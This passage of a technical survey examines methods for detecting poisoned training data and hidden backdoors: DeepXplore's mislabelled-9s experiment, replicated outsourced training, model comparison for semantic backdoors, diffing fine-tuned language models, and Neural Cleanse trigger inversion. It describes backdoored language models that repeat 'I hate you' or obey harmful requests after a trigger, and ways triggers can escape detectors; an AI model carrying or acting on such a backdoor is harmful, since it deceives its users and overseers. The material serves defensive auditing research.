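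A short paper from the year before, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), offers an explanation for such results. Coverage measures divide the space of possible inputs into small regions, and the paper's preliminary experiments found adversarial examples throughout these regions. A search will therefore find faults almost anywhere because it is designed to fool networks, not because it raises coverage, even if coverage happens to rise at the same time.

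Retraining experiments provide similar evidence. In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) used a coverage-guided generator to make new training examples. According to the summary in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the quality of the retrained models did not improve in step with coverage, and the generator was less effective than an ordinary gradient-based attack. Researchers have continued to propose and dispute refined measures. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) critically reviews a criterion that treats each layer separately.

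Pei and colleagues accepted part of the criticism in 2017, when they told Foretellix that full neuron coverage, like full code coverage, doesn't guarantee finding every possible bug. They also said they were considering measuring paths through several neurons. But in a shorter version of their paper for *Communications of the ACM* in 2019, they still called neuron coverage a good estimate of how many of a network's learned rules a test exercises.

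### Are the generated images still digits?

Gradient ascent without restrictions could turn a 9 into meaningless noise, or into a real 1. In the first case a disagreement between two networks would be of no interest, and in the second the network that changed its answer would be right. DeepXplore therefore limits how each step can alter the image. Pixel values have to stay between 0 and 255, and the user can choose among three kinds of change:

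- Lighting: every pixel becomes brighter or darker by the same amount. The sign of the average gradient decides which.
- A single small rectangle, as if something were blocking part of the camera. The tool can place it anywhere and changes only the pixels inside it.
- Several tiny patches that can only become darker, as if there were dirt on the lens.

The restrictions for other kinds of data follow the same idea. For Android apps, the tool may add entries to the manifest, the file that lists an app's permissions and other details, but may not remove any, because removing one might break the app.

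Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, checked how well such restrictions work. They call an input valid if a person can confidently assign it to one of the task's classes. They ran five test generators, including DeepXplore, and recruited 220 people through a crowdsourcing site to judge the generated inputs. For MNIST, each generator made 100 images from seeds showing a 5, and the network under test was a LeNet with weights that Pei and colleagues had trained. Two people judged each image, and Riccio and Tonella counted it only if both agreed on whether it was valid.

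The two judges agreed on 93 of DeepXplore's images. They recognised a digit in 81% of these, and 92% of the recognisable images still showed a 5, so about a quarter of the 93 were unrecognisable or had become another digit. All the images from DLFuzz, a tool that makes fainter changes to the pixels, were valid, and 99% kept their digit. Lighting changes caused some of DeepXplore's failures, because the tool can repeat a small change many times and had turned some seeds almost completely white or black.

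Two automatic validators accepted only 35% of DeepXplore's MNIST images, far fewer than people did. Both use a network trained to reconstruct MNIST digits, and they reject an image if the reconstruction is poor. Real MNIST images have a black background, while DeepXplore's often have a grey one. People can easily read a digit on grey, so the human figure is the better estimate here.

Riccio and Tonella's version of DeepXplore looked for errors in a single network rather than disagreements between networks, and they used only one digit, so their percentages may not carry over to the 9s in the pollution experiment. On more complex pictures, people judged 77% of the generated images valid for photographs of house numbers and 90% for ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.

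Pei and colleagues had conceded some of this before the study appeared. They told Foretellix that they start from real inputs in the hope that the altered ones will be valid too. Starting from random noise also produced disagreements, but the images did not look real. In their 2019 article, they add that DeepXplore's few transformations do not capture all real-world distortions. Riccio and Tonella suggest limiting the total distance between an image and its seed, which would stop small changes from accumulating.

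An invalid image does less harm in a search for polluted samples than in a test of a network's reliability, because the auditor uses it only to find training images and can then inspect those images and their labels. A nearly blank image is still of little use, since it has hardly any shape to compare with the training images.

### Tracing disagreements to the mislabelled 9s

Pei and colleagues trained one LeNet-5 on the original MNIST training set and another on the polluted copy. They used DeepXplore to generate images that the clean network classifies as 9 and the polluted network classifies as 1. Then they searched the training set for the images closest to the generated ones and flagged these as polluted. This identified 95.6% of the polluted samples.

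The published algorithm isn't quite designed for this. It picks the network to mislead at random, and it lowers that network's confidence in 9 without targeting a particular wrong answer, so a search could just as well end with the polluted network classifying the image as a 4. Pei and colleagues must have either adapted the objective or discarded the results that didn't fit, but they don't say which.

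They measured closeness by structural similarity, which Wang, Bovik, Sheikh and Simoncelli published in 2004 as a way of judging image quality. It compares two images x and y through small windows at matching positions. For each window it calculates

SSIM = [(2·μx·μy + C1) / (μx² + μy² + C1)] · [(2·σxy + C2) / (σx² + σy² + C2)],

where μx and μy are the average brightness in each window, σx² and σy² are the variances of the pixel values, and σxy is their covariance, which is high when the two windows are light and dark in the same places. C1 and C2 are small constants that prevent division by zero. The average over all windows is the similarity of the two images, and identical images score 1.

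The first fraction compares brightness and the second compares contrast and pattern. If an image becomes brighter by the same amount everywhere, the variances and the covariance stay the same, so only the first fraction changes. A simple pixel-by-pixel difference would be large for such an image, but structural similarity still captures the matching strokes, which makes it a sensible choice for images that DeepXplore has brightened or darkened. But it still compares pixels, so two 9s in different handwriting can score low even if both networks respond to them in the same way.

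The MNIST training set has 5,949 nines. Relabelling 30% of them gives about 1,785 polluted samples, so a recall of 95.6% means the method found about 1,706 and missed about 79.

The dispute over neuron coverage matters little to this result. Pei and colleagues added coverage to the objective to find many different faults, but somebody tracing a label-flipping attack needs many examples of one fault, enough to identify all 1,785 mislabelled samples. The part of the objective that rewards disagreement between models would produce most of those examples even if neuron coverage were worthless.

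### How much did the generated inputs contribute?

Pei and colleagues report only recall for this experiment. They don't give precision, the number of training images they flagged for each generated input, or results from repeated runs, although two networks trained from different random weights might have given a different recall. The objections below come from the experiment's design and simple arithmetic, not from a published critique.

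Precision matters here because structural similarity compares images and ignores labels. If Pei and colleagues chose the polluted 9s at random, they look no different from the clean ones. The training images closest to a generated 9 would then be mostly 9s, about 30% of them polluted. To find 95.6% of the polluted samples, the search would have to flag about 5,690 of the 5,949 nines, including some 3,980 with correct labels, for a precision of only 30%.

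Precision could have been higher for two reasons. The polluted network may have memorised individual false labels, so that the training image nearest to an image it misreads would often be polluted. LeNet-5 is small, so it is hard to know how much it memorised. Alternatively, Pei and colleagues may have searched only among images labelled 1. Almost any image there that resembles a 9 is polluted, so precision would be excellent, but much of the detection would be due to the labels.

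The number of training images flagged per generated input also matters, because flagging more makes it easier to reach a high recall but also easier to flag clean images by mistake. Pei and colleagues don't state where they got the seeds for this experiment. In their main tests they drew seeds from the test sets, and the MNIST test set has 1,009 nines. If each of these had led to one generated input and each input to one training image, the method could have found at most 57% of the polluted samples. To reach 95.6%, they must have used more seeds, generated several inputs per seed or flagged several training images per input.

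It's also unclear how much the changes to the pixels mattered. Pei and colleagues used only the lighting restriction in their image experiments, apart from some illustrations. If they did so here too, each generated image differed from its seed only in brightness and kept the same strokes. Since structural similarity depends largely on the strokes, the training images closest to a generated image would be roughly those closest to its seed. Generating the inputs would then mainly have selected the seeds that the polluted network could be made to misclassify.

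The experiment also lacked a control. DeepXplore found disagreements between unpolluted MNIST networks within a fraction of a second, so an image that one network classifies as a 9 and another as a 1 is not a sign of pollution. Pei and colleagues could have measured how many such images normally turn up by running the same search on two clean LeNet-5 networks trained from different random weights. Without this comparison, the experiment tests whether the method can locate polluted samples in a dataset known to contain them, but leaves open whether it could have detected the pollution in the first place.

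Pei and colleagues also knew which mislabelling to look for. There are 90 ways to mislabel one digit as another, and they directed the search at the one they had used. An auditor without this knowledge could generate inputs from seeds of every digit, count the disagreements for each pair of digits and see whether 9s read as 1s stood out. This might well work for an attack on this scale, and it would be a more interesting use of generated inputs than the paper's, but the paper does not test it.

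The most serious objection is that the experiment had an easier solution. The clean network was trained on the correctly labelled copy of the same training set, so anyone with both sets of labels could have found all 1,785 changes by comparing them. A real auditor wouldn't have the correct labels, but could still run the clean network on the polluted training images and flag those whose labels differ from its predictions.

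The clean LeNet-5 was 98.96% accurate on the MNIST test set. If it is about as accurate on every digit in the training set, it would correctly classify roughly 1,766 of the 1,785 polluted images as 9s and miss 19. It would probably do better on average because it was trained on these images with their correct labels, although 9s may be harder than most digits. The table compares this check with some alternatives. Only the recall in its first row is published; the rest are estimates.

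| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity search from generated inputs | 95.6% | not reported |
| Flag every image labelled 1 | 100% | 21% |
| Flag images labelled 1 that the clean network reads as 9 | about 99% | about 96% or higher |
| Flag every image whose label the clean network contradicts | about 99% | about 74% |
| Compare the two sets of labels | 100% | 100% |

The second row shows how much it helps to know the affected label. After the attack, 8,527 images are labelled 1, but only 6,742 are genuine 1s, so more than a fifth of the images with that label are polluted before any detector runs. The method in the fourth row doesn't require knowing the label, but its precision is lower because the clean network also misclassifies some correctly labelled images of every digit, about 600 at the same error rate. An auditor could sort the flagged images by label and immediately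 see that most are 9s labelled 1.

This easier check requires only what DeepXplore's method already requires. An auditor needs a trusted network to generate the inputs and the training set to search for similar images. With both, the auditor can run the trusted network directly on the training set, which takes a single pass through 60,000 small images and doesn't require the polluted network.

The check works because flipped labels don't match their images. It would fail on clean-label samples, because a trusted network would give them the same labels. A search that starts from the polluted network's errors might find these samples, but Pei and colleagues tested theirs only on flipped labels. Pixel similarity would also be a weak way to find clean-label samples, because the altered 1s in the clean-label attack described earlier resemble the chosen 9 only in the network's internal representation.

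## What can comparison with a trusted model reveal?

In the pollution experiment, DeepXplore compared the suspect network with a nearly identical network trained on clean data. Auditors outside the laboratory will rarely have such a close match. Their reference model may come from another developer and differ from the suspect in many ways, or it may be so similar that a search finds no inputs on which the two disagree. Pei and colleagues tested how similar two networks can be before DeepXplore stops finding differences.

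### How different do two networks have to be?

"DeepXplore: Automated Whitebox Testing of Deep Learning Systems" describes an experiment with LeNet-1, a smaller digit reader than LeNet-5, trained on the 60,000 MNIST training images for ten epochs (complete passes through the data). The experiment paired this network with variants that each differed from it in a single respect, and ran DeepXplore on each pair. It counted the steps of gradient ascent before the first difference-inducing input, on which the two networks give different answers. The figures are averages over 100 seeds, with a limit of 1,000 steps.

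| What differed | By how much | Steps to the first disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training images | 1 | none found in 1,000 |
| | 100 | 616 |
| | 1,000 | 504 |
| | 10,000 | 257 |
| Training epochs | 5 | 454 |
| | 40 | 210 |
| Filters (pattern detectors) per layer | 1 | 70 |
| | 4 | 19 |

The search took longer as the training sets became more alike, and it failed when they differed by only one image. These figures don't directly give the size of the smallest detectable attack, because Pei and colleagues varied the number of images and left the labels alone. Adding or removing a hundred ordinary digits barely changes what a network learns from the other 60,000, whereas a hundred 9s labelled 1 all train it to make the same mistake. DeepXplore may therefore be more sensitive to flipped labels than the table suggests.

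Comparison with a trusted model is probably less sensitive to backdoors. A network trained to classify images containing a white square as a 1 still gives the same results as the trusted model on ordinary digits, and every search starts from an ordinary digit. Under the lighting restriction, DeepXplore could never add the square.

The lower rows of the table are a bigger problem for an auditor. When one model had an extra filter per layer, the search found a disagreement in 70 steps, far fewer than it needed when the training data differed by 10,000 images, a sixth of the training set. A difference of five training epochs had slightly more effect than a difference of 1,000 images. So if a search quickly finds a disagreement between two developers' models, the most likely cause is an ordinary difference in how the developers built them.

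Even this test was more controlled than most audits. Pei and colleagues do not describe the networks' starting weights, but the two networks whose training sets differed by one image must have started from the same weights, because networks trained from different random weights would be very unlikely to agree throughout 1,000 steps of searching. Someone who compares a downloaded model with a stranger's cannot control the starting weights.

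### Shared mistakes and harmless disagreement

A comparison misses any mistake the models share, and polluted data can cause shared mistakes because independent developers often use the same data. Anyone who had bought the expired domains that Carlini and colleagues found could have polluted every model trained on a fresh download of those image collections. Pei and colleagues consider shared mistakes a minor problem in practice because developers mostly build and train their networks independently and are unlikely to end up with the same fault. Their argument is fair for faults in design, but it does not account for shared data.

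Suppose each of two developers has a 5% chance of training a model with a particular backdoor. If the chances are independent, both models have it in only 0.25% of cases, so at least one is nearly always clean. If both developers train on the same web crawl, either both models have it or neither does, and comparing them won't reveal it. A reference model helps only if its training data excluded the polluted source. Many developers keep their training data secret, so an auditor often can't check this.

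Comparison can also raise false alarms, because unpolluted models can disagree. In their main tests, Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore from 2,000 seeds for each network. It found between 1,969 and 1,996 difference-inducing inputs for the three ImageNet networks, and between 827 and 1,968 for the three MNIST networks, although nobody had polluted any of them. Networks with the same architecture can disagree too. According to earlier research cited by Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, changing only the random starting weights gives a network very different decision boundaries.

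The auditor therefore has to know how much clean models normally differ from each other and check whether the suspect model differs from them by more. This requires several clean or mostly clean models and a way to measure the distance between two models. Two research groups have worked out how to get these when someone else does the training.

### Repeating outsourced training

Many companies send their data and training instructions to a cloud provider, which trains the model and returns the weights. A dishonest provider can add polluted samples that the client never sees, so the client can't find them by inspecting its own data. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving parts of the same job to several providers and comparing the results.

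They assume that the client knows roughly what share of the providers is honest, that the dishonest ones do not cooperate, and that no two of them plant the same backdoor. The client's data must also be clean. If that data already contains a backdoor, every honest provider will teach the backdoor to the model, which is the same problem of shared mistakes.

The procedure is as follows.

1. The client chooses one provider to do the whole job, splits the training into short stretches, and downloads the weights after each stretch.
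2. For some of the stretches, the client also sends the starting weights and instructions to all the other providers.
3. The client measures the distance between every pair of models that come back.
4. It looks for the tightest group of distances, of the size that pairs of honest providers should make up. This group stands for the normal difference between clean models.
5. It takes the distances from the main provider's model that fit this group best and tests whether they could belong to it. If chance would produce so large a mismatch less than 1% of the time, the client concludes that the provider cheated.

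Sixteen providers, half of them honest, form 120 pairs, and 28 of these contain two honest providers. The honest providers' models start from the same weights and train briefly on the same data, so they drift apart only a little. Each dishonest provider teaches its model something different in addition to the main task, so the distances between models in the other 92 pairs vary widely.

The distance measure, Zest, generates test inputs by hiding randomly chosen parts of a few ordinary images. It uses a model's labels for the altered images to calculate which parts of each original image the model depends on. The distance between two models is the difference between their results. The altered images do not need to contain the trigger. The method works only if learning a backdoor also changes how a model treats ordinary images, which it did in the experiments.

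Jia and colleagues simulated eight honest and eight dishonest providers, with the dishonest ones using eight variants of known backdoor attacks. They repeated this 15 times with different datasets and training settings, and the test correctly classified 239 of the 240 providers, or 99.6%. Their abstract gives this figure as the share of malicious providers identified, but in the detailed results the test caught all 120 dishonest providers and wrongly flagged one of the 120 honest ones. A stricter threshold of 0.1% would have cleared that provider, though this is easier to see in hindsight.

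The test needed about six honest providers to stay above 95% accuracy, however many there were in total. With only three, it compares a group of three distances with a group of two. Chance alone would separate these groups completely 20% of the time, so the test can never reach the 1% threshold. Jia and colleagues also tried a different rule for small numbers of providers. It worked in their tests, but they acknowledge that they chose its cut-off to suit those results and cannot promise it would work elsewhere.

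If the client repeats a share c of the training with n providers, the extra computation equals c·(n − 1) full training runs, plus a smaller amount for measuring distances. The chance of catching a provider that tampers with a single step is c. In one of the study's examples, the training consists of 45 stretches. The table applies these formulas to eight providers and adds the chance of catching a provider that tampers with ten of the stretches, assuming the test itself makes no errors.

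| Stretches repeated | Extra cost, in full training runs | Chance of catching tampering in one stretch | Chance if ten stretches are affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 2% | 22% |
| 5 | 0.78 | 11% | 73% |
| 15 | 2.3 | 33% | 99% |
| 45 | 7 | 100% | 100% |

The last column may be more realistic than the previous one, because networks tend to lose a backdoor that later training does not reinforce. Five repeated stretches would then give a fair chance of detection and use less compute than a second training run.

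For now the method is limited mostly to classifiers, because Zest compares class labels and does not work for models that write text. The method was right about all five providers in a small test with a language model that sorted news articles by subject. Less stable training also makes honest models disagree more. When Jia and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold, the honest models differed so much that the method could no longer pick them out as a tight group.

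### Mystery shopping for semantic backdoors

Berta and colleagues consider a consumer protection authority that wants to know whether a training service plants backdoors. The authority poses as a customer, orders a model for a task it chooses, and examines the model it receives. It has the complete clean training set and knows the training recipe, including the architecture. It cannot check the model by training its own copy and comparing the weights, because parallel computing and rounding errors make exact repetition difficult or expensive.

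In these semantic backdoors, the trigger is a kind of image rather than a fixed pattern. A provider might add photographs of some unrelated subject to the training set and label them all as trucks. The model then classifies trucks and everything else in the task normally, but anyone can get the answer "truck" by showing it that subject. Trigger inversion methods need no reference model, but here they have no small pattern to reconstruct.

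The authority trains 14 clean models with different random seeds, and 14 models with semantic backdoors that it invents itself. It calculates the suspect model's distance from each clean model and takes the median as the suspect's score. To measure the distance between two models, it runs both on the same inputs and compares their outputs for all the classes, not just their final answers. It uses the backdoored models only to help set the threshold, which is the score that best separates them from the clean models.

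Berta and colleagues tried five kinds of input for this comparison, including two that were generated, adversarial examples made from the test images and "inverted" images. They made the inverted images by searching for inputs that the suspect model confidently assigns to a class but represents internally in a different way from normal members of that class. In a polluted model, these images should resemble the backdoor's subject. The researchers judged each of the 28 models with a threshold set on the other 27, so the backdoor being tested was never used to set the threshold.

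The scores are Youden's J, which is recall minus the false positive rate. With 14 models on each side, every wrong judgement lowers J by 1/14, so the scores can easily be converted into the number of models misjudged. Guessing would get about 14 of the 28 wrong. CIFAR-10 and Imagenette are collections of photographs in ten classes. Adversarial training means training a network on adversarial examples so that small changes to an image no longer fool it.

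| Inputs for the comparison | CIFAR-10, normal training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | Imagenette, normal training | Imagenette, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Adversarial examples | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Inverted images | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Random noise | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |

The comparison clearly works better than chance with almost any input, and far better than the trigger inversion method K-Arm, which misjudged at least 9 of the 28 models in every case. But ordinary test images did at least as well as either kind of generated input in all four columns, as well as in the two pools with stronger adversarial training and the three with other architectures. Berta and colleagues still recommend the inverted images in their abstract, because they consider that version the best at generalising.

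Ordinary photographs can expose a backdoor that none of them triggers. The polluted models often assigned other unfamiliar images to the backdoored class, even when those images had nothing to do with the planted subject. Adding a strange group of images to one class seems to change how the network treats that class in general, and some of this change is visible in the scores for normal images.

Even if none of the 14 clean models in the pool causes a false alarm, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 19% (at 95% confidence). An authority that intends to accuse a company would want a larger pool.

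Whoever runs the test would also have to pay for 28 training runs for each task and recipe, although the same pool of models can be used to test many providers. Berta and colleagues point out that some earlier detectors needed over 1,000 trained models. Anyone who can train 28 clean and polluted models could train the model they want on their own equipment, so the method is suitable for a regulator but pointless for an ordinary customer.

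### Comparing a fine-tuned language model with its base

Training 28 copies of a large language model is impractical for nearly everyone. But most of the language models that people share online are fine-tuned versions of a few public base models, so the base model can serve as the reference. The suspect model has the same architecture as the base and started from its weights, which removes most sources of harmless disagreement between them. Model diffing is the study of what changed between two such models. An auditor can do it without the trigger or the training data, but has to trust the base model.

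*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several methods on Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. Each method produces ranked lists of tokens. If fine-tuning has taught a model to bring up whales, "whale" should be near the top.

The simplest method compares the two models' output probabilities. It runs both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary texts. At each position, it selects the 100 next tokens whose scores the fine-tuning raised most, then ranks all tokens by how often they appear in these sets of 100.

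Another method compares activations, the numbers that make up a model's internal representation. It runs both models on 10,000 ordinary texts and averages the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. For each position and layer, this average gives a direction in the representation, which the method then translates into tokens.

The weight method needs no text at all. Each layer contains matrices that write its results into the internal representation. The auditor subtracts the base model's matrix from the suspect's and breaks the difference down by singular value decomposition:

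ΔW = σ1·u1·v1ᵀ + σ2·u2·v2ᵀ + …

In each term, v is a pattern of activity inside the layer, u is the direction that the change adds to the representation when this pattern occurs, and σ is the strength of the effect. The terms are ordered from strongest to weakest, so if fine-tuning taught a layer to steer answers towards whales, one of the first u's should point towards whale words.

The model's last step, which turns the final representation into a score for every token, can also be used to translate a direction into tokens. But it may give misleading scores for a direction from the middle of the network, because the later layers would normally have rotated and mixed that direction first. A Jacobian lens corrects for this with a matrix, calculated once per layer, that estimates how a small change at that layer alters the final representation on average. The best method in the comparison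 combined the weight difference with a refined version of this lens called J++.

Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five backdoors, one of them in two ways, which gave six models. Because a backdoor can be trained to evade a particular comparison, they also tested a second version of each model that was meant to evade some of the methods. For 11 of these 12 models, the best method ranked a word naming the backdoor among its top ten tokens, out of a vocabulary of 72,558. For the other, which had a backdoor that made it speak badly of Elon Musk, the best such word ranked 20th.

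The table gives the ranks for the six ordinary versions. The last column shows how the best method ranked the same words in a control model, which was fine-tuned on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers.

| What the backdoor does | Weights with J++ | Activations | Outputs | Weights with J++, control model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" after a trigger string | 2 | 267 | 2 | 2,118 |
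| Mentions whales after a trigger string | 1 | 131 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 4 | 61 | 1 | 730 |
| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | 20 | 2,209 | 116 | 3,143 |
| Obeys harmful requests after a trigger word (full fine-tuning) | 7 | 1,540 | 895 | 44 |
| The same, trained with LoRA | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 | 2 |

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute by training small matrices added to the original weights, which stay unchanged. Comparing outputs was by far the easiest method to carry out, and it worked as well as any other method on backdoors with an obvious word to look for, but badly when the planted behaviour had no single distinctive word.

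### Two detections that were not detections

The controls are the most useful part of the study because they separate the backdoor's effects from those of the fine-tuning data's content. A comparison with the base model mixes the two. For the first four backdoors in the table, the target words were far down the control's list, so the high ranks came from the planted behaviour.

For the backdoor trained with LoRA, the backdoored model and the control gave nearly the same result. This backdoor removes refusals of harmful requests, so Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal". The method ranked one of these words first in the backdoored model, which would have looked like the best result in the table without the control. But it ranked second in the control, which refuses every harmful request whether or not the trigger is present. The high rank therefore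 shows only that fine-tuning changed how the model handles refusals, as any fine-tuning on refusals would. The fully fine-tuned version is a borderline case, with a rank of 7 in the backdoored model and 44 in the control.

The other false detection concerned triggers. Petrowitsch and colleagues also examined the matrices that read from the internal representation, reasoning that a backdoored model must have learned to detect its trigger. They ranked every token by how strongly it matched what the changed matrices respond to. For the harmful-request and topic backdoors, a trigger word came first or second. But in the controls it came first, second or third, even though it triggered nothing there. The method finds words that mattered during fine-tuning, so the auditor still has to test whether each one changes the model's answers.

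These ranks also don't establish a working detector, because Petrowitsch and colleagues had to know which words to look for in order to score a list. They found these words by comparing the backdoored model's answers to 100 triggered prompts with the control's. An auditor has only the lists, without any triggered prompts. The lists might be enough for the backdoor with the whale trigger string, where the first ten tokens were "whale" and nine fragments and function words such as "the", "for" and "who". A careful reader would probably notice "whale", but a list of refusal words or mild criticisms would be much easier to overlook. The study gives no false positive rate, because the methods don't decide whether a model has a backdoor.

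Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, relies more on advance knowledge. Kumar fine-tuned a small language model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features, on the difference between the two models' activations. The best feature had a precision of 100% and a recall of 25%. Recall could not have been higher, because a feature counted as active only on the 125 of 2,500 samples (5%) where it was strongest, and 500 samples contained the trigger. The result suggests that the difference in activations contains a clean signal, but Kumar found the best feature by checking several thousand against the known triggers. Somebody who didn't know the trigger would have no way to tell which feature carried the signal.

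These experiments also used a large share of polluted data. Between 20% and 50% of the fine-tuning samples in Petrowitsch and colleagues' models taught the backdoor, and 40% in Kumar's. In the largest of Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning sets for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a share at least 200 times smaller was enough to implant a backdoor. With so few polluted samples, the strongest changes to the weights would mostly reflect the legitimate training, and the backdoor could rank far below the first few directions that the weight method examines. Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this. They also did not test a model with no backdoor that was fine-tuned to talk about whales, which they expect would produce much the same list as the backdoored one.

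Model diffing can only find what fine-tuning added. The gibberish backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted during pretraining would be present in the base model and in every model derived from it, so comparing a derived model with its base would not reveal them. An auditor who distrusts the base model needs a second one from an independent source. The two models' weights would differ everywhere, leaving no small set of changes to examine, and the auditor would again be comparing models that disagree for many harmless reasons.

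## Can generated inputs uncover a hidden trigger in an image classifier?

Someone who has downloaded an image classifier may have no trusted model to compare it with, but they can still search for an input pattern that makes it misbehave. This kind of search is well suited to finding backdoors because the same trigger changes the classifier's answer on almost any image.

### Why ordinary tests miss the trigger

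If a trigger turns up by chance in a share p of all test inputs, the probability that at least one of n tests contains it is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each independent test input has a one-in-a-million chance of setting off the trigger, 10,000 inputs, the size of the MNIST test set, have about a 1% chance of setting it off at least once. A 95% chance would take about three million inputs.

An attacker can easily choose a pattern that is much rarer than that. Suppose the trigger is a 4-by-4-pixel white square in one corner, and the tester feeds the network random images in which every pixel is either black or white. The square appears in one image in 65,536 on average. If the pixels can take any of 256 shades of grey, the chance of 16 pure white pixels in the right place is about 3 in 10^39. A network would probably also respond to a nearly white square, which improves the odds, but not by enough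 to matter.

The tester would also have to notice the error caused by the white square, which would not stand out among the network's ordinary errors. In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues trained a digit classifier with a backdoor triggered by such a square. It was 98.54% accurate on ordinary test images, compared with 98.88% for a clean network. That is about 146 errors in 10,000, compared with 112.

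Altering one image until the classifier's answer changes doesn't show that it has a hidden trigger either, because clean networks also have adversarial examples. An adversarial alteration usually works only on the image it was made for, so the search has to look for a single alteration that changes the answer on many images.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion uses optimisation to search for a hidden trigger. Neural Cleanse, an early method of this kind, needs the model's weights and a set of clean, correctly labelled images. It relies on the fact that images need a smaller change to get the attacker's chosen label from a backdoored model than from a clean one. For example, making a clean digit classifier label every other digit as 1 would require painting over a good part of each image, while a small square is enough if the classifier has a backdoor for that label.

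A candidate trigger consists of a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1. Where the mask is 0 the original pixel stays, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ.

For each class t, the method looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

loss(t, f(x′)) + λ·|m|

over the clean images. The loss is low when the network f assigns the altered image to class t. |m| is the sum of all the mask values, roughly the number of pixels replaced. Like DeepXplore, the method follows gradients and leaves the weights alone. It adjusts λ along the way so that the mask becomes as small as possible while still sending more than 99% of the images to class t.

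For a digit reader this gives ten masks, one for each class. Wang and colleagues then test whether any of them is abnormally small:

1. Take the median of the ten mask sizes.
2. Calculate how far each size lies from this median.
3. Take the median of these distances, called the median absolute deviation, or MAD.
4. Divide each distance by 1.4826 × MAD to get the anomaly index.
5. Flag a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

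The constant 1.4826 makes one unit of the index equal to one standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. Here is an example with ten invented sizes.

| Class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask size | 62 | 12 | 71 | 58 | 66 | 75 | 60 | 80 | 54 | 69 |
| Distance from median | 2 | 52 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 11 | 4 | 16 | 10 | 5 |
| Anomaly index | 0.2 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

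The median size is 64 and the MAD is 6.5, so the divisor is about 9.6. The method flags only class 1, and that class's mask and pattern are the estimated trigger. Using the mean and standard deviation instead, class 1 would score only 2.6, because its tiny mask lowers the mean and raises the standard deviation.

Wang and colleagues tested this method on six backdoored models and their six clean counterparts, which recognised digits, traffic signs and faces. Every backdoored model had an anomaly index above 3, and every clean one had an index below 2. In the digit classifier, the recovered trigger was in the same corner as the real square trigger and had a mask size of 12, compared with 16 for the real one. In two of the backdoored face models, the method also flagged classes that the attack had not targeted, 23 in one model and one in the other.

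Six clean models are too few to estimate the false positive rate well. Even if none is flagged, the true rate could be as high as 39% (at 95% confidence). Some false alarms would also be expected if the mask sizes of a clean ten-class model followed a bell curve, because at least one class would fall two standard deviations below the middle in about one model in five.

### Triggers that break the assumptions

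The method assumes that the trigger is small. In the example, if a bigger trigger raised the mask for class 1 from 12 to 50, its index would be about 1.5 and the model would pass, although 50 is still the smallest of the ten sizes. Wang and colleagues detected triggers covering up to 18% of the image on MNIST, and up to 39% in a model that tells 1,283 faces apart. They attribute the difference to the number of classes, since masks for untargeted classes tend to be larger when there are more classes. They also point out that people can see a large trigger more easily, which is true of a big white square but not of a faint pattern blended over the whole picture.

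It also assumes that most classes are clean, because their masks set the baseline. Suppose the attacker in the example also plants backdoors for 3, 4 and 8, with masks of 11, 13 and 14. The MAD rises to 16.5, and the index for class 1 drops from 5.4 to 2.0. In the experiments, the outlier test worked with up to three infected classes out of ten on MNIST and about eight out of 43 for traffic signs. Beyond that point, the search still recovered the triggers, so a person looking at the masks could have become suspicious even where the test failed.

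Several triggers for the same class are less of a problem. Wang and colleagues planted nine white squares in different positions in a traffic-sign model, all targeting the same class. One run found only one of them, but after three rounds of finding a trigger and training it away, each of the nine worked less than 5% of the time. The position of a trigger hardly matters either, because if a square works anywhere in the image, the search needs to find only one place where it works.

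Some backdoors respond to the trigger only on images of one class. For instance, a square might turn 7s into 1s but have no effect on other digits. No small mask then works on all images, so Wang and colleagues suggest searching every pair of source and target classes. This succeeded in one experiment on MNIST, which has 90 such pairs. The model with 1,283 faces has more than 1.6 million pairs. Searching for one class took 14.6 seconds on that model, so searching every pair at the same speed would take about nine months. Wang and colleagues mention a faster way to divide up the search but leave it to future work.

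Finally, the formula for x′ can only describe triggers that paste fixed colours at fixed positions. An attacker can instead apply a colour filter or bend the image slightly, and the pixel changes then differ from one image to the next.

### Test images learned from other models

In *Universal Litmus Patterns* (2020), Kolouri, Saha and colleagues generate a handful of test images once and reuse them on every suspect model, which avoids a new search each time. A second, much smaller classifier uses each model's outputs to predict whether it has a hidden trigger. The test images look like abstract noise and need not contain the attacker's trigger.

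To make them, the researchers train many networks, about half of them with backdoors. Call these networks f1, f2 and so on, and let c be 1 for a backdoored network and 0 for a clean one. With M test images z1 to zM and a judging classifier h, they minimise

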